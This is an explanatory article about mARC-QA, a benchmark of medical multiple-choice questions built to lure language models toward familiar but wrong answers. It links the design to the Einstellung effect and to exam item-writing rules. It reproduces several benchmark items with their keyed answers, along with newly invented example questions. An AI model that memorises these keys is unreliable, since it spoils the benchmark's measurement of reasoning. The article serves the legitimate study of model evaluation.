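# Medical benchmark questions that set a rare line of reasoning against a familiar wrong answer

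## What are these questions, and what do they rely on?

A multiple-choice question describes a lethargic patient who has no brain and takes an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting. One wrong answer comes from suspecting a brain bleed, which medical texts regularly link to anticoagulants.

The question comes from mARC-QA, a benchmark of 100 questions written to test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) present it in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare systems. A medical graduate should know every fact needed to answer the mARC-QA questions, but medical texts seldom combine those facts in the way the questions require, so the inference is called a rare reasoning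 path. The lure is the wrong option that completes the common textual pattern, included to attract a model that follows the pattern and neglects the case.

### The format, and an exam that models have nearly mastered

Medical examiners call the text before the answer options the stem. It is usually a short patient case that ends in a question. The key is the option that the question writers count as correct, and every other option is a distractor. In the single-best-answer format, the test-taker picks one option, and the key only has to be better than the rest. A distractor may be sensible for many patients but wrong for the patient in the stem.

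Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a results page from a company that tests AI models, reproduces an ordinary exam question about a 27-year-old woman with a mutation in a chloride transporter, a history of chronic bronchitis, and a brother who has similar infections and is infertile. The student must choose the true statement about a vitamin deficiency that her illness may cause. This requires recognising cystic fibrosis, recalling that it hinders the absorption of fat and fat-soluble vitamins, and recalling that one of these, vitamin K, is necessary for clotting. The key is therefore the option about a prolonged prothrombin time (PT), a measure of how long blood takes to clot. The distractors describe deficiencies of other vitamins: blood vessels growing into the cornea (riboflavin), a triad of confusion, paralysed eye muscles and unsteady movement (thiamine), and a deficiency that raw eggs make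 worse (biotin). The question takes several steps, but textbooks repeat each one often, so a system that had absorbed them could do well here whether or not it reasoned.

The question comes from MedQA, a public dataset from 2020 whose questions and options derive from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the exam doctors take to get a licence to practise in the US. MedQA became a standard test of medical knowledge in language models, and the best models now answer nearly all of its questions correctly. On Vals AI's list, GPT 3.5 scores 58% and GPT 4o scores 88%. In April 2026, OpenAI's o1 ranked first with 96.52%, ahead of GPT 5.1 with 96.38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37%. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models.

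The company's stated reason is that almost all recent models score over 95%, though in its own table only thirteen models are above that line and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is at 92%. Scores at the top have levelled off, however. A model from 2024 still led the list well over a year later, and first and third place are three questions apart out of the 2,000 that Vals AI drew from the dataset, which is too close to separate the best models. Vals AI also points out that MedQA has been public since 2020, so developers may have trained their models on the test questions.

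### Why training might favour the familiar answer

The suspicion behind mARC-QA goes further than leaked exam questions. It concerns the way in which language models learn from text of any kind.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The first and largest stage of training uses next-token prediction, in which a program runs the model over an enormous body of text and compares each prediction with the token that follows. The penalty at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty.

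Some invented numbers show why the training procedure could favour familiar completions. Suppose the training text holds 10,000 passages about a patient on an anticoagulant who becomes drowsy after a fall. In 9,000 of them the patient turns out to have a brain bleed, and exactly one of the other 1,000 concerns a patient without a brain. A model that ignores everything else in the passage and always gives the bleed a probability of 0.9 receives a total penalty of about 3,250 for predicting whether a bleed follows. The passage about the patient without a brain contributes 2.3 of that. The missing brain can be called a blocker, a detail that makes the usual association inapplicable, and training on these passages alone does almost nothing to make the model take it into account.

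The arithmetic makes the worry reasonable, but it doesn't show how any real model behaves. A model computes its forecasts from the whole stem, including the blocker. Some grasp of anatomy and negation lowers the penalty on many other passages, and a model may apply it to the unusual case too. Developers also train their models further after this first stage, and they train reasoning models (which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer) partly by rewarding correct solutions. Kim and colleagues also prompted every model to write out its reasoning before choosing an option, so each answer depended on a long series of forecasts rather than a single one.

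Kim and colleagues draw on earlier work by McCoy and colleagues to link training to failure. That work hypothesised that models do worse in low-probability situations because training on next-token prediction favours probabilistic strategies over robust deduction. Kim and colleagues apply this hypothesis to medicine, where a model with such a bias should do well on cases that resemble its training text and go wrong when a common cue appears in an uncommon case.

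### The Einstellung effect in people

The term used for this kind of failure, the Einstellung effect, comes from the psychology of problem solving. It is the tendency to keep using a familiar method when the problem requires a different one. "Einstellung" is German for a setting or an attitude. The American psychologist Abraham Luchins published the classic demonstration, an experiment with water jars, in 1942.

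Luchins gave people three unmarked jars of known capacity and asked them to measure out a certain amount of water by filling the jars and pouring from one into another. In one of the early problems, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. All five introductory problems could be solved the same way. The two critical problems that followed could be too, but they also had a shorter solution. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, an article by two psychologists who study the effect, works through one of these, with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised method gives 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but 23 − 3 also gives 20.

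According to Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet's summary of Luchins's results in *Inflexibility of Experts*, more than 80% of the participants missed the short method and kept using the long one. The figure varies somewhat by group. In *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, Shulman (1951) cites 77% long solutions on the first two critical problems for one sample of college freshmen.

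It is hard to call that a mistake, since the long method does produce 20 units. The next problem was more telling because only the short method could solve it. DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* lists one of this type, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The practised long method leaves 42 units, while 28 − 3 gives 25. Bilalić and colleagues report that 64% of participants failed such a problem, compared with 5% of a control group that had skipped the introductory problems. This comparison supports the conclusion that practice caused the failures.

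Later work qualifies the size of the effect. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, repeated the experiment with 81 undergraduates and varied the number of introductory problems from none to 40. The share of students who used the short method on both of the critical problems that followed was 76% with no introductory problems, 22% after one and 7% after 40. Luchins had remarked that practice beyond the first problem made no difference, but these results contradict that. Failure was also much rarer than in his data. After five introductory problems, the number he had used, every student solved the problem that required the short method, and more than half failed it only after 40. The dependence on repetition fits the argument about language models fairly well, since a common medical association may occur many thousands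 of times in their training text, though this is an analogy between two very different kinds of learner.

The effect also reaches experts working in their own field. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report asking strong chess players to find the quickest checkmate in a position. One solution was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that every good player knows, and the other was a less familiar mate in three. Half of the International Masters found the shorter mate, as did 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, the weakest of the three groups. When the researchers moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked, all the players found the shorter one. The familiar idea had reduced their performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker, who would have almost no chance of beating them in a game.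 Recordings of eye movements suggest how this happens. Players said they were looking for something shorter, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. Bilalić and colleagues propose that the same narrowing of attention lies behind many everyday biases, including those of doctors who settle on a diagnosis early and miss what does not fit it.

One chess result fits poorly with how Kim and colleagues use the Einstellung effect. In the position with two solutions, the familiar idea was second best but still won the game. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, also tested positions in which the familiar move was a blunder, and all of the experts and most of the novices avoided it. The lure in a mARC-QA question is like that blunder, because the blocker rules it out. If models still choose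 it, they are making a mistake that the chess experts did not make, and their behavior resembles human Einstellung less closely than the shared name implies. There is also no counterpart to Luchins's control group, since nobody can give the same questions to an equally capable copy of the model that has never seen the familiar pattern.

### The name and the hypothesis

mARC stands for "medical abstraction and reasoning corpus". The name echoes the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering earlier puzzles helps little.

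Kim and colleagues do not explicitly say why they borrowed ARC's name, but their introduction makes the motive fairly clear. They cite ARC as a case in which language models failed at tasks that even children may solve, which was a fair description of the models they had in view, from 2024 and earlier. They wanted medical questions that were likewise easy for someone who thinks about the case but hard to answer by memorisation. The parallel is only partial, because ARC puzzles require almost no outside knowledge and the solver must produce the answer, whereas a mARC-QA question requires medical training and includes the right answer among the options. A model can therefore miss a mARC-QA question through ignorance or get it right by luck, and ARC largely rules out both.

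In its careful form, the benchmark's hypothesis is that high scores on medical exams may partly reflect the matching of statistical patterns in training text, and to that extent overstate how well a model can reason about a patient. This is compatible with models knowing a great deal of medicine, and with following a pattern usually being the right thing to do, for doctors as well. The hypothesis predicts that models that do very well on exams will lose much of their accuracy when the pattern points to a wrong option. The best models that Kim and colleagues tested did score only about 50%, against an average of 66% for five physicians, but a low score could equally mean that the questions are hard or that some of the answer keys are doubtful. A narrower prediction is that the models' errors will cluster on the familiar wrong answer rather than spread evenly over all the wrong options.

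## How is such a question built?

A question writer has to supply the familiar wrong answer, and make sure it is wrong, for a model's errors to cluster on it. Kim and colleagues do not list the steps for doing this, but their description of the design and the questions themselves imply a sequence.

A question from Kim and colleagues' dataset shows the sequence. A 70-year-old man has an old throat injury and a completely blocked nose, and surgeons have replaced his lips with a zipper. Two of the options are emergency operations that open an airway through the front of the neck. The others are a tube through the nose, a brain scan, and an attempt to open the zipper.

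The writer starts from a default rule, an association that is usually sound: here, that a patient with a blocked upper airway needs a new opening below the blockage. The throat injury and the blocked nose are the cues that bring this rule to mind. The zipper is the blocker, because the patient can breathe through the mouth if it opens. The writer adds a lure, an operation on the neck, which would be right for most patients with these cues. The key, or correct answer, is to try the zipper. Reaching it takes a rare reasoning path, since hardly any medical text is likely to have discussed a zippered mouth. The only fact required is that people can breathe through their mouths.

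Kim and colleagues deliberately kept to simple material that medical schools teach widely and early, to make it easier to tell whether a wrong answer comes from inflexible reasoning or from ignorance.

The blocker can change what has to be done first without making the familiar diagnosis false. In another question, a 27-year-old woman, about seven weeks after her last period, has sudden abdominal pain, vaginal bleeding and a blood pressure of 85/50. These are the textbook signs of a ruptured ectopic pregnancy (one implanted outside the womb), and one option is immediate surgery. The diagnosis may well be right, but her oxygen saturation is 76.1234%, when a healthy person's is usually above 95%, and the keyed answer is to give oxygen. In a real emergency department, one person would give the oxygen while another called the surgeon, so the conflict between the two answers comes partly from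 the single-best-answer format.

### A familiar cue with decisive counterevidence

Kim and colleagues name three ways to make a familiar response wrong, and every question uses at least one. The most clear-cut is cue conflict, in which the blocker rules out what a prominent cue suggests.

Their main example is the patient without a brain. In the full version that Kim and colleagues published, a lethargic 40-year-old has an invented condition, "Nobrain syndrome", and lacks a brain, a brainstem, eyes and limbs. He is on life support and takes warfarin, an anticoagulant, along with aspirin, which also makes bleeding more likely. An electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, does not show a rhythm that healthy people have, even when staff flash lights at him. The test-taker must choose what to do immediately:

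- a CT scan to rule out a brain bleed
- an MRI scan to rule out a stroke
- a repeat EEG
- additional history (the key)
- fresh frozen plasma and vitamin K, which counteract warfarin

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the plasma and vitamin K.

Largely the same team later put the reasoning into logical notation. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, use four letters for a slightly simplified version of the case:

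- **K** is background medical knowledge. It holds two rules: anyone with a brain bleed has a brain, and anyone with anencephaly, the absence of a brain from birth, has no brain.
- **C** is the cue: this patient takes an anticoagulant.
- **B** is the blocker: this patient has anencephaly.
- **H** is the familiar hypothesis: this patient has a brain bleed.

In symbols, the two rules in K are

BrainBleed(x) → BrainPresent(x)

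Anencephaly(x) → ¬BrainPresent(x)

where x stands for any patient, the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The default rule is C ⇒def H, or "if the patient takes an anticoagulant, presume a brain bleed". The label "def" marks it as a presumption, which a reasoner should drop when other information contradicts it. The rules in K have no exceptions, and with B they exclude H in four steps:

1. The patient has anencephaly. This is B.
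2. Anyone with anencephaly has no brain, so the patient has no brain.
3. Anyone with a brain bleed has a brain. Turned around, this means that anyone without a brain has no brain bleed.
4. The patient therefore has no brain bleed, which is ¬H.

Shidara and colleagues write this as K ∪ {B} ⊢ ¬H, meaning that "not H" follows from K with B added. Adding H as well produces a contradiction, because H implies that the patient has a brain and step 2 establishes that he has none. The proof needs both K and B, because K contains nothing about this patient and B means nothing to a reader who does not know what anencephaly is. C plays no part in the proof and remains true. The patient does take an anticoagulant, but it poses no danger to his brain because he does not have one.

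The proof is valid, but the default rule is rough. Most people on anticoagulants do not have a brain bleed, and no doctor would presume one from the prescription alone. The suspicion comes from the drug combined with reduced alertness, a symptom that Shidara and colleagues label S but leave out of the rule. They also assume that clinicians hold the rule, and separate evidence would be needed to show whether the lure is the more probable text.

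The deduction proves ¬H, but it doesn't prove that the key is correct. It rules out the CT scan, which would look for a bleed that cannot exist, and similar reasoning rules out the MRI and the repeat EEG. A missing brain would produce the absent rhythm, and flashing lights can do little for a patient without eyes. Plasma and vitamin K are harder to exclude. GPT-4o justified them partly by the possibility of bleeding inside the skull, which contradicts the stem, but also by a possible clotting problem, which does not. A patient on warfarin can bleed into the gut, for example. A better objection to these treatments is that nothing in the stem points to bleeding anywhere. Kim and colleagues defend the key with a sensible judgement about priorities, not a deduction. They argue that the lethargy may be long-standing, so a doctor should find out about its history before treating it.

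Shidara and colleagues count the CT scan as the trap and the request for more clinical information as the correct reasoning. GPT-4o's error on the published version fits neither category. A researcher counting Einstellung errors would have to decide in advance which other options also follow from the default rule.

The result also depends on what goes into K. A doctor's background knowledge surely includes the rule that a lethargic patient has a brain, since lethargy is a state of reduced alertness. With that rule added, the stem contradicts itself before anyone mentions a bleed, and in standard logic every conclusion follows from a contradiction, including H. Test-takers therefore have to accept that a missing brain rules out a brain bleed while ignoring that it also rules out lethargy. The proof also depends on how the blocker is worded. Infants with anencephaly often have a brainstem,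 which can bleed. The published stem rules this out by removing the brainstem, but several versions in the dataset mention only "cerebral agenesis", the absence of the cerebrum, and the proof is weaker for them.

### An option to ask for more information

An ordinary exam question nearly always contains enough information to settle on one action. In what Kim and colleagues call information-sufficiency gating, the writer makes a diagnosis or treatment look plausible but withholds something that would justify it, such as an important part of the history or a simple examination. The test-taker has to notice that the information is missing. In mARC-QA, 53% of the questions include an option to defer action and seek more clinical data.

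An earlier dataset called MEDIQ was part of the motive. Kim and colleagues report that it showed language models were poor at asking for missing information in simulated consultations.

Doctors seldom wait for certainty, so the test-taker has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. Suppose, for illustration, that a treatment adds 4 units of health for a patient who has the suspected disease and removes 1 unit from a patient who does not. If *p* is the probability of the disease, the expected benefit of treatment exceeds the expected harm when 4*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.2. If *p* is lower, or if a quick examination could easily move it across that threshold, the examination should usually come first. In the missing-brain question, the probability of a brain bleed is zero, so treating one cannot be justified, however much the treatment would help a patient who had one.

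A less extreme example in the dataset of Kim and colleagues concerns a 62-year-old man who arrives at the emergency department wearing tight medieval gauntlets. His family doctor's practice had measured a low blood pressure, and a nurse now reports 60/20. He says he feels in shock at the news, faints, and wakes up lightheaded. Two of the options are intravenous fluids and two are drugs that support the circulation. The keyed answer is to acquire more clinical data, presumably because the gauntlets make the reading doubtful. The word "shock" works well as a cue because in medicine it means failing circulation, while the patient means that he is upset. However, a man who has just fainted may be ill, so the keyed answer is defensible only if getting the extra data takes very little time.

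This manipulation has a weakness that a question writer could easily avoid. In at least 22 of the questions, the correct answer is simply to request more history, examination or clinical data. A test-taker who noticed this could pick that option whenever it appeared and get those questions right without reading the stems. To prevent that, the set would need a good number of questions in which the same option is tempting but wrong because the patient needs treatment at once.

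### A threshold that the context shifts

Doctors make many decisions by comparing a number with a cutoff, such as a blood pressure below which they begin treatment. The question writer exploits this habit by choosing a value close to a familiar cutoff and adding context that makes the cutoff inappropriate. Kim and colleagues call the correct response re-anchoring, which means judging the number against the patient's own baseline and often leads to holding back or checking further.

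Their question about a man who lives on a space station appears to work this way. He has spent his whole life there, and his normal blood pressure is about 90/60. He arrives at the station's emergency department and seems to be asleep. His pulse is slow, at 40 beats per minute, and his blood pressure is 75/59, described in the question as critically low by Earth's standards. The options for the best emergency action are an electric shock to the heart, epinephrine, norepinephrine, establishing an airway, and trying to wake him up, which is the answer marked correct.

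The numbers suit the manipulation. Doctors often use mean arterial pressure, which is roughly one third of the upper number plus two thirds of the lower, and in patients with shock they commonly aim for at least 65 mmHg. The man's reading gives (75 + 2 × 59) / 3, or about 64, just under that target. His normal pressure gives 70, so he is only about 6 mmHg below his usual level. For someone whose usual pressure is 120/80, the same reading would be a drop of about 29 mmHg.

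The context makes the blood pressure reading less alarming, but not harmless. His upper pressure is still 15 units below normal and his pulse is slow, so this question has no proof like the one about the missing brain. The answer key depends on the order of actions. Kim and colleagues point out that the first step with someone who appears unconscious is to try to wake him, which they call widely taught and intuitively obvious. If he opens his eyes and speaks, he was asleep, and the situation is much less urgent.

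GPT-4o chose norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Its written explanation, which Kim and colleagues reproduce, mentions that the man's normal pressure is low but still treats the new reading as a sign of possible shock. It rejects waking him because that might not correct the pressure or the pulse. The explanation therefore included the relevant context but gave the new reading too much weight.

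It is debatable how rare the line of reasoning is in this case, because first-aid courses teach people to check for a response before doing anything else. The setting is unusual, and perhaps so is listing such an ordinary action among emergency drugs.

### Blood pressure in an amputated limb

The third published example combines a doubtful number with a bad way of checking it. A 4-year-old boy who has never had a left arm lost part of his right arm a month ago, when surgeons amputated it below the elbow. He arrives with broken legs after a car accident. An experienced critical care nurse has measured a blood pressure of 55/30 on his right arm. He is in distress and says that his arms and legs hurt. His chest X-ray is normal, and the inside of his mouth is dry. The options are:

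- an electric shock to correct the heart rhythm
- a repeat blood pressure measurement on the forehead
- a cast for a broken arm
- maintenance intravenous fluids (the key)
- discharge home

The default rule is that a doctor who distrusts a measurement should repeat it. The amputation brings this rule to mind by giving a reason to distrust the blood pressure reading. The blocker is in the option itself, because a blood pressure cuff doesn't work on the forehead. The cast is a smaller trap, since the broken bones are in his legs. With the blood pressure in doubt, the test-taker has to rely on the other findings. Three of them suggest dehydration, which is treated with fluids: a dry mouth, a sodium of 145, which is at the top of the normal range, and a hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) of 45%, which is high for a four-year-old.

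OpenAI's o1 chose the forehead. It reasoned that the boy had no suitable limb for a standard cuff, that an accurate reading had to come before any treatment, and, incorrectly, that specialised pediatric cuffs for the forehead exist. According to Kim and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, failed similarly, and its written reasoning showed the same false belief. Shidara and colleagues report that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, rejected the forehead and treated the boy according to his condition. Whether o1's error came from rigid thinking or from a mistaken belief about medical equipment is open to dispute.

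The amputation is a weaker reason to distrust the nurse's reading than it first appears. An operation below the elbow leaves the upper arm, where a cuff normally goes, so the reading could be correct. If it is, the boy is in serious danger. A common rule of thumb puts the lowest acceptable systolic pressure for a child at 70 plus twice the age in years, which is 78 for him. He would need more fluid, and faster, than a maintenance drip provides. No option offers that, and maintenance fluids come closest. If the keyed answer only has to be the best of the five, it is therefore correct whether or not the test-taker trusts the reading.

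Six related questions in the dataset of Kim and colleagues have the opposite correct answer. In one, a boy born without a left arm has a broken arm after an accident, and the blood pressure in his right arm is 70/40. The broken arm must be his right, so the cuff was on the injured arm and the reading is suspect. The correct answer is to recheck his blood pressure elsewhere, which can be done on a leg. An intravenous fluid bolus, a large dose given quickly, is a wrong option. Rechecking is wrong in one version and right in the other because of where the new measurement would take place. A model with a fixed preference for or against rechecking could not answer both correctly.

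### The finished set

The team wrote the 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Most questions in Kim and colleagues' dataset have five options and a few have more, so random guessing should get about 20% right. The dataset is also on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, under the benchmark's earlier name, *M-ARC* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025). That page lists a maximum of seven options. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes the benchmark in a suite of 30 medical benchmarks.

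The questions cover 12 fields: neurology, neurosurgery, infectious disease, obstetrics and gynecology, ophthalmology, the head and neck (including ears, nose and throat), blood diseases and cancer, gastroenterology, lung medicine, critical care, cardiology, and emergency medicine. Kim and colleagues included a question if at least two of three physicians thought it reasonable for a medical graduate to answer. This vote checked fairness and difficulty but did not test whether the lure attracts anyone. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on physicians' expertise to select the material, rather than selecting it systematically.

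The questions cover a narrower range of situations than the list of fields suggests. In the dataset of Kim and colleagues, nine questions concern a patient with an absent brain or cerebrum, and six concern blood pressure in a patient with a missing limb. In 18 more, the correct answer is wholly or partly to give oxygen. Those three ideas account for a third of the benchmark, and other families of similar questions include one about patients from the year 2050 whose brain-stimulation devices need checking. A model that can work out one question in a family will probably get most of the others right, so the set contains considerably fewer than 100 independent tests. Kim and colleagues say the benchmark is small because the questions are difficult to write, and the many variants fit that explanation.

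The three manipulations may also describe the finished questions more accurately than they describe how the team wrote them. The first version of the paper, which Kim and colleagues posted in February 2025, reports 100 questions, 53% of them with an information-seeking option. It discusses the lure and the missing information at length, but it does not mention shifted thresholds or list the three manipulations. The journal version that November adds the list and the explicit limit on the knowledge required. The published record does not show that the team sorted the questions by manipulation before testing any models, though they may have had all of this in mind from the start. The paper gives no count for cue conflict or for shifted thresholds.

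### A new question built by the same steps

The following question is a new illustration and does not come from mARC-QA.

> A 31-year-old cyclist hits a parked car and breaks three of his lower left ribs. His blood pressure is 84/50 and his pulse is 128. A chest X-ray shows no blood around the lungs. Surgeons removed his spleen when he was six, and a scan last month showed no remaining splenic tissue. Which organ is the most likely source of his bleeding?
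>
> A. Spleen
> B. Left kidney
> C. Gallbladder
> D. Appendix
> E. Urinary bladder

The default rule is that broken lower left ribs and signs of blood loss point to the spleen, which lies just beneath those ribs and bleeds heavily when it tears. The cues are the broken ribs, low blood pressure and fast pulse. The blocker is the childhood operation. Option A is the lure. The key is B because the left kidney also lies partly behind the lowest left ribs, whereas the gallbladder and appendix are normally on the right and the bladder is low in the pelvis. A medical graduate knows all of this from basic anatomy.

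In the same notation, K contains the rules that a bleeding spleen requires a spleen and that a patient with no splenic tissue has no spleen. C is the broken ribs, B is the absence of splenic tissue, and H is a bleeding spleen. K and B exclude H, just as they excluded the brain bleed. The question includes the scan because bits of splenic tissue sometimes survive the operation, and without the scan a careful test-taker could defend option A. The published stem removes the brainstem to prevent a similar objection.

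If the writer deletes the sentence about the operation and the scan, the key becomes A and nothing else has to change, which helps confirm that the blocker alone changes the answer. An option to request more information would spoil the question, because a surgeon would want an ultrasound or a CT scan before naming any organ, and a test-taker could reasonably defend choosing that option.

The question is probably easy as it stands, because the stem states the blocker outright. The writer could hide it by saying instead that the man has taken penicillin every day since an abdominal operation at age six. Doctors sometimes prescribe daily penicillin to people without a spleen, who are prone to certain severe infections. The new version would be harder, but a wrong answer would be less informative, because a test-taker who chose the spleen might have followed the familiar pattern or might not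 have known what the penicillin was for.

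## How do these questions differ from ordinary exam questions?

People who write licensing exams also want to know why a candidate got a question wrong, and they have detailed rules to keep the reason clear. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME, 2021) sets out such rules in its *Item-Writing Guide*, which draws on its staff's work on the USMLE. Some mARC-QA questions follow these rules, and others break them on purpose.

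### The rules for licensing questions

An exam starts from a blueprint, which lists the topics and the number of questions on each. In NBME's example, an exam on the heart and circulation might have ten questions on ischemic heart disease, six on high blood pressure and two on one type of heart failure. A licensing authority uses exam questions as a sample to estimate how much of general medicine a candidate has mastered. NBME advises that a written exam typically needs 100 or more questions to give a reproducible score.

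Each ordinary exam question should concern a common or potentially catastrophic problem. NBME tells writers to avoid "zebras", medical slang for rare diagnoses, and in an older edition of its rules, *Test-Item Writing*, it asks for problems that doctors would meet in real life. Atypical details are acceptable for more advanced candidates. In one NBME example, a 30-year-old farmer is wheezing and short of breath. The most likely diagnosis is still asthma, although his job might suggest farmer's lung, a much rarer disease. The tempting wrong answer here is the rare one, whereas in mARC-QA it is the familiar one.

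NBME also has a "cover-the-options" rule, under which a well-prepared candidate should usually be able to answer from the stem alone. The cystic fibrosis question from MedQA breaks this rule, because nobody could guess which true statement about a vitamin deficiency the writer wanted. The mARC-QA question about the man without a brain probably breaks it too, since few people would reply "additional history" if asked what to do for him immediately.

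Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, in effect applied the rule to models by giving fourteen of them exam questions without the options and having another model judge the free-text answers. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that drop may come from questions that break the rule by having no single answer without the options, so it may overstate how much the models rely on recognising the right option.

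Other rules remove accidental clues, such as a correct option that is longer than the rest. These clues help models as well as people. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited the options of 306 medical image questions to remove these length differences, and the models' accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points.

The rule against trick questions matters most for mARC-QA. Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002), in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, checked 31 guidelines against 27 textbooks and 27 research studies and reviews. An online summary of their list, *Haladyna (2002)*, includes the instruction to avoid trick items. Haladyna and Downing's earlier list from 1989, reproduced in the Schreyer Institute's *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Rules*, describes trick items as those that "mislead or deceive examinees into answering incorrectly".

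By that definition, a question with a lure is a trick question. The best defence is that the rule protects a different kind of measurement. A trick on a licensing exam can make a candidate who knows the medicine lose marks, and it adds difficulty unrelated to the exam's purpose. Kim and colleagues want to measure resistance to misleading cues, so they intend that difficulty. This defence is strong when the stem states the blocker openly, as it does with the missing brain. It is weaker for the question about the man in gauntlets, which depends on the two meanings of "shock".

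### How examiners judge a question from the answers

After an exam, examiners use the answers to check each question. Item difficulty is the share of test-takers who answered correctly, so a higher number means an easier question. The discrimination index measures how well the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. In its simplest form, it is the share of the highest scorers on the whole exam who answered the question correctly minus the share of the lowest scorers who did. NBME describes a version that correlates success on the question with the total score. A functioning distractor is commonly defined as a wrong option that at least 5% of test-takers choose.

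Suppose 200 students answer a question with five options. The table shows how many chose each option, with separate columns for the 50 students who did best on the whole exam and the 50 who did worst.

| Option | All 200 | Top 50 | Bottom 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (key) | 120 | 42 | 18 |
| B | 46 | 6 | 18 |
| C | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The difficulty is 120/200, or 0.60. The discrimination index is 42/50 − 18/50, or 0.48, which is high. B and C are functioning distractors, with 23% and 10% of the answers. D and E drew only 4% and 3%, so a writer might replace them.

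A question can become much harder for weak students without a familiar wrong answer to lure them. The USMLE used three versions of a question about a kidney disease in children. One named the disease, one briefly described a patient, and one described the patient at more length. NBME reports that 99%, 98% and 98% of the top fifth of students answered these versions correctly, compared with 90%, 82% and 66% of the bottom fifth, so the gap grew from 9 points to 32. In the longest version, the bottom group's wrong answers were spread fairly evenly, with between 5% and 10% of the group choosing each distractor.

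Examiners become suspicious of a question when wrong answers concentrate on one option. NBME compares two questions that 34% of test-takers answered correctly, both with a discrimination index of 0.30. On the first, three distractors attracted 22%, 22% and 17%, and NBME sees little cause for concern. On the second, a single distractor attracted 32% of all test-takers and 44% of the top group, so NBME wants an expert to check whether that option is also correct. In another example, 43% chose one distractor and only 31% chose the key, and the top group also slightly preferred the distractor. NBME would not score that question until an expert had reviewed it.

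In mARC-QA, a lure that works well produces the same statistics as a faulty question. If most models choose the same wrong option, they may all be following a familiar pattern, or the answer key may be wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore inspected the questions that all twelve of their main models missed and on which at least eight chose the same wrong option.

Only five physicians took mARC-QA, too few for the usual statistics on its human results to be conclusive. Each physician makes up 20% of the sample, so a distractor that one person chose by accident would count as functioning, and an examiner would learn very little from dividing five people into high and low scorers. Kim and colleagues ran each model 15 times, but repeated runs of one model don't count as independent examinees.

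### One topic written both ways

The following two questions are new illustrations about the same sign, a wide pupil that does not react to light. Bleeding inside the skull can cause it by pressing on the nerve that narrows the pupil. The ordinary question could read:

> A 54-year-old man falls from a ladder and hits the right side of his head. He is awake at first but becomes drowsy over the next hour. His right pupil is wide and does not react to light. His left pupil is normal. Which of the following is the most likely cause of the change in his right pupil?
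>
> A. Bleeding between the skull and the brain
> B. Damage to the sympathetic nerves in the neck
> C. Opioid poisoning
> D. Inflammation of the right optic nerve
> E. Bleeding into the brainstem at the level of the pons

The correct answer is A, and a prepared student could give it without seeing the options. The distractors are all conditions that affect the eyes, but B, C and E typically make pupils smaller, and D leaves both pupils the same size. These distractors should attract a student who remembers that a condition affects the pupils but has forgotten how. The topic also belongs in an exam blueprint because this kind of bleeding can kill within hours.

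The adversarial question uses the same sign:

> A 54-year-old man cuts his hand on a broken window. He did not hit his head, and he is alert and talking normally. His right pupil is wide and does not react to light. His left pupil is normal. He takes his right eye out once a month to wash it. Which of the following is the most appropriate next step?
>
> A. CT scan of the head
> B. Intravenous mannitol to lower the pressure inside the skull
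> C. Cleaning and closing the cut
> D. Eye drops to narrow the right pupil
> E. Surgery to drain blood from the skull

The usual rule is that a wide, unreactive pupil means dangerous pressure inside the skull, which makes option A the tempting wrong answer. But this eye is taken out for a monthly wash, so it must be artificial, with a painted pupil. The correct answer is C. The question requires even more basic knowledge than the ordinary version, but few medical texts are likely to discuss whether a glass eye reacts to light.

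The second question involves a trade-off that the first does not. If the man had hit his head and become drowsy, he would need a scan even with an artificial eye, so the stem has to rule out both the head injury and the drowsiness. Ruling them out makes the key defensible, but it also makes the lure less tempting, because an alert man with a cut hand is unlikely to have a brain bleed. In the ordinary question, the fall and the drowsiness support the key.

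The man with the glass eye is a more plausible patient than a man with a zipper for lips, because he could walk into any emergency department. An examiner would probably still reject the question, because it takes up space on the exam without testing anything a doctor needs to have learned.

### What a score means

A licensing exam helps decide whether a person should be licensed. NBME wants questions with a range of difficulties and thinks a question gives little information if more than 95% or fewer than 30% of test-takers answer it correctly. Kim and colleagues wanted to expose a particular weakness in models, so a question that every strong model fails is useful to them.

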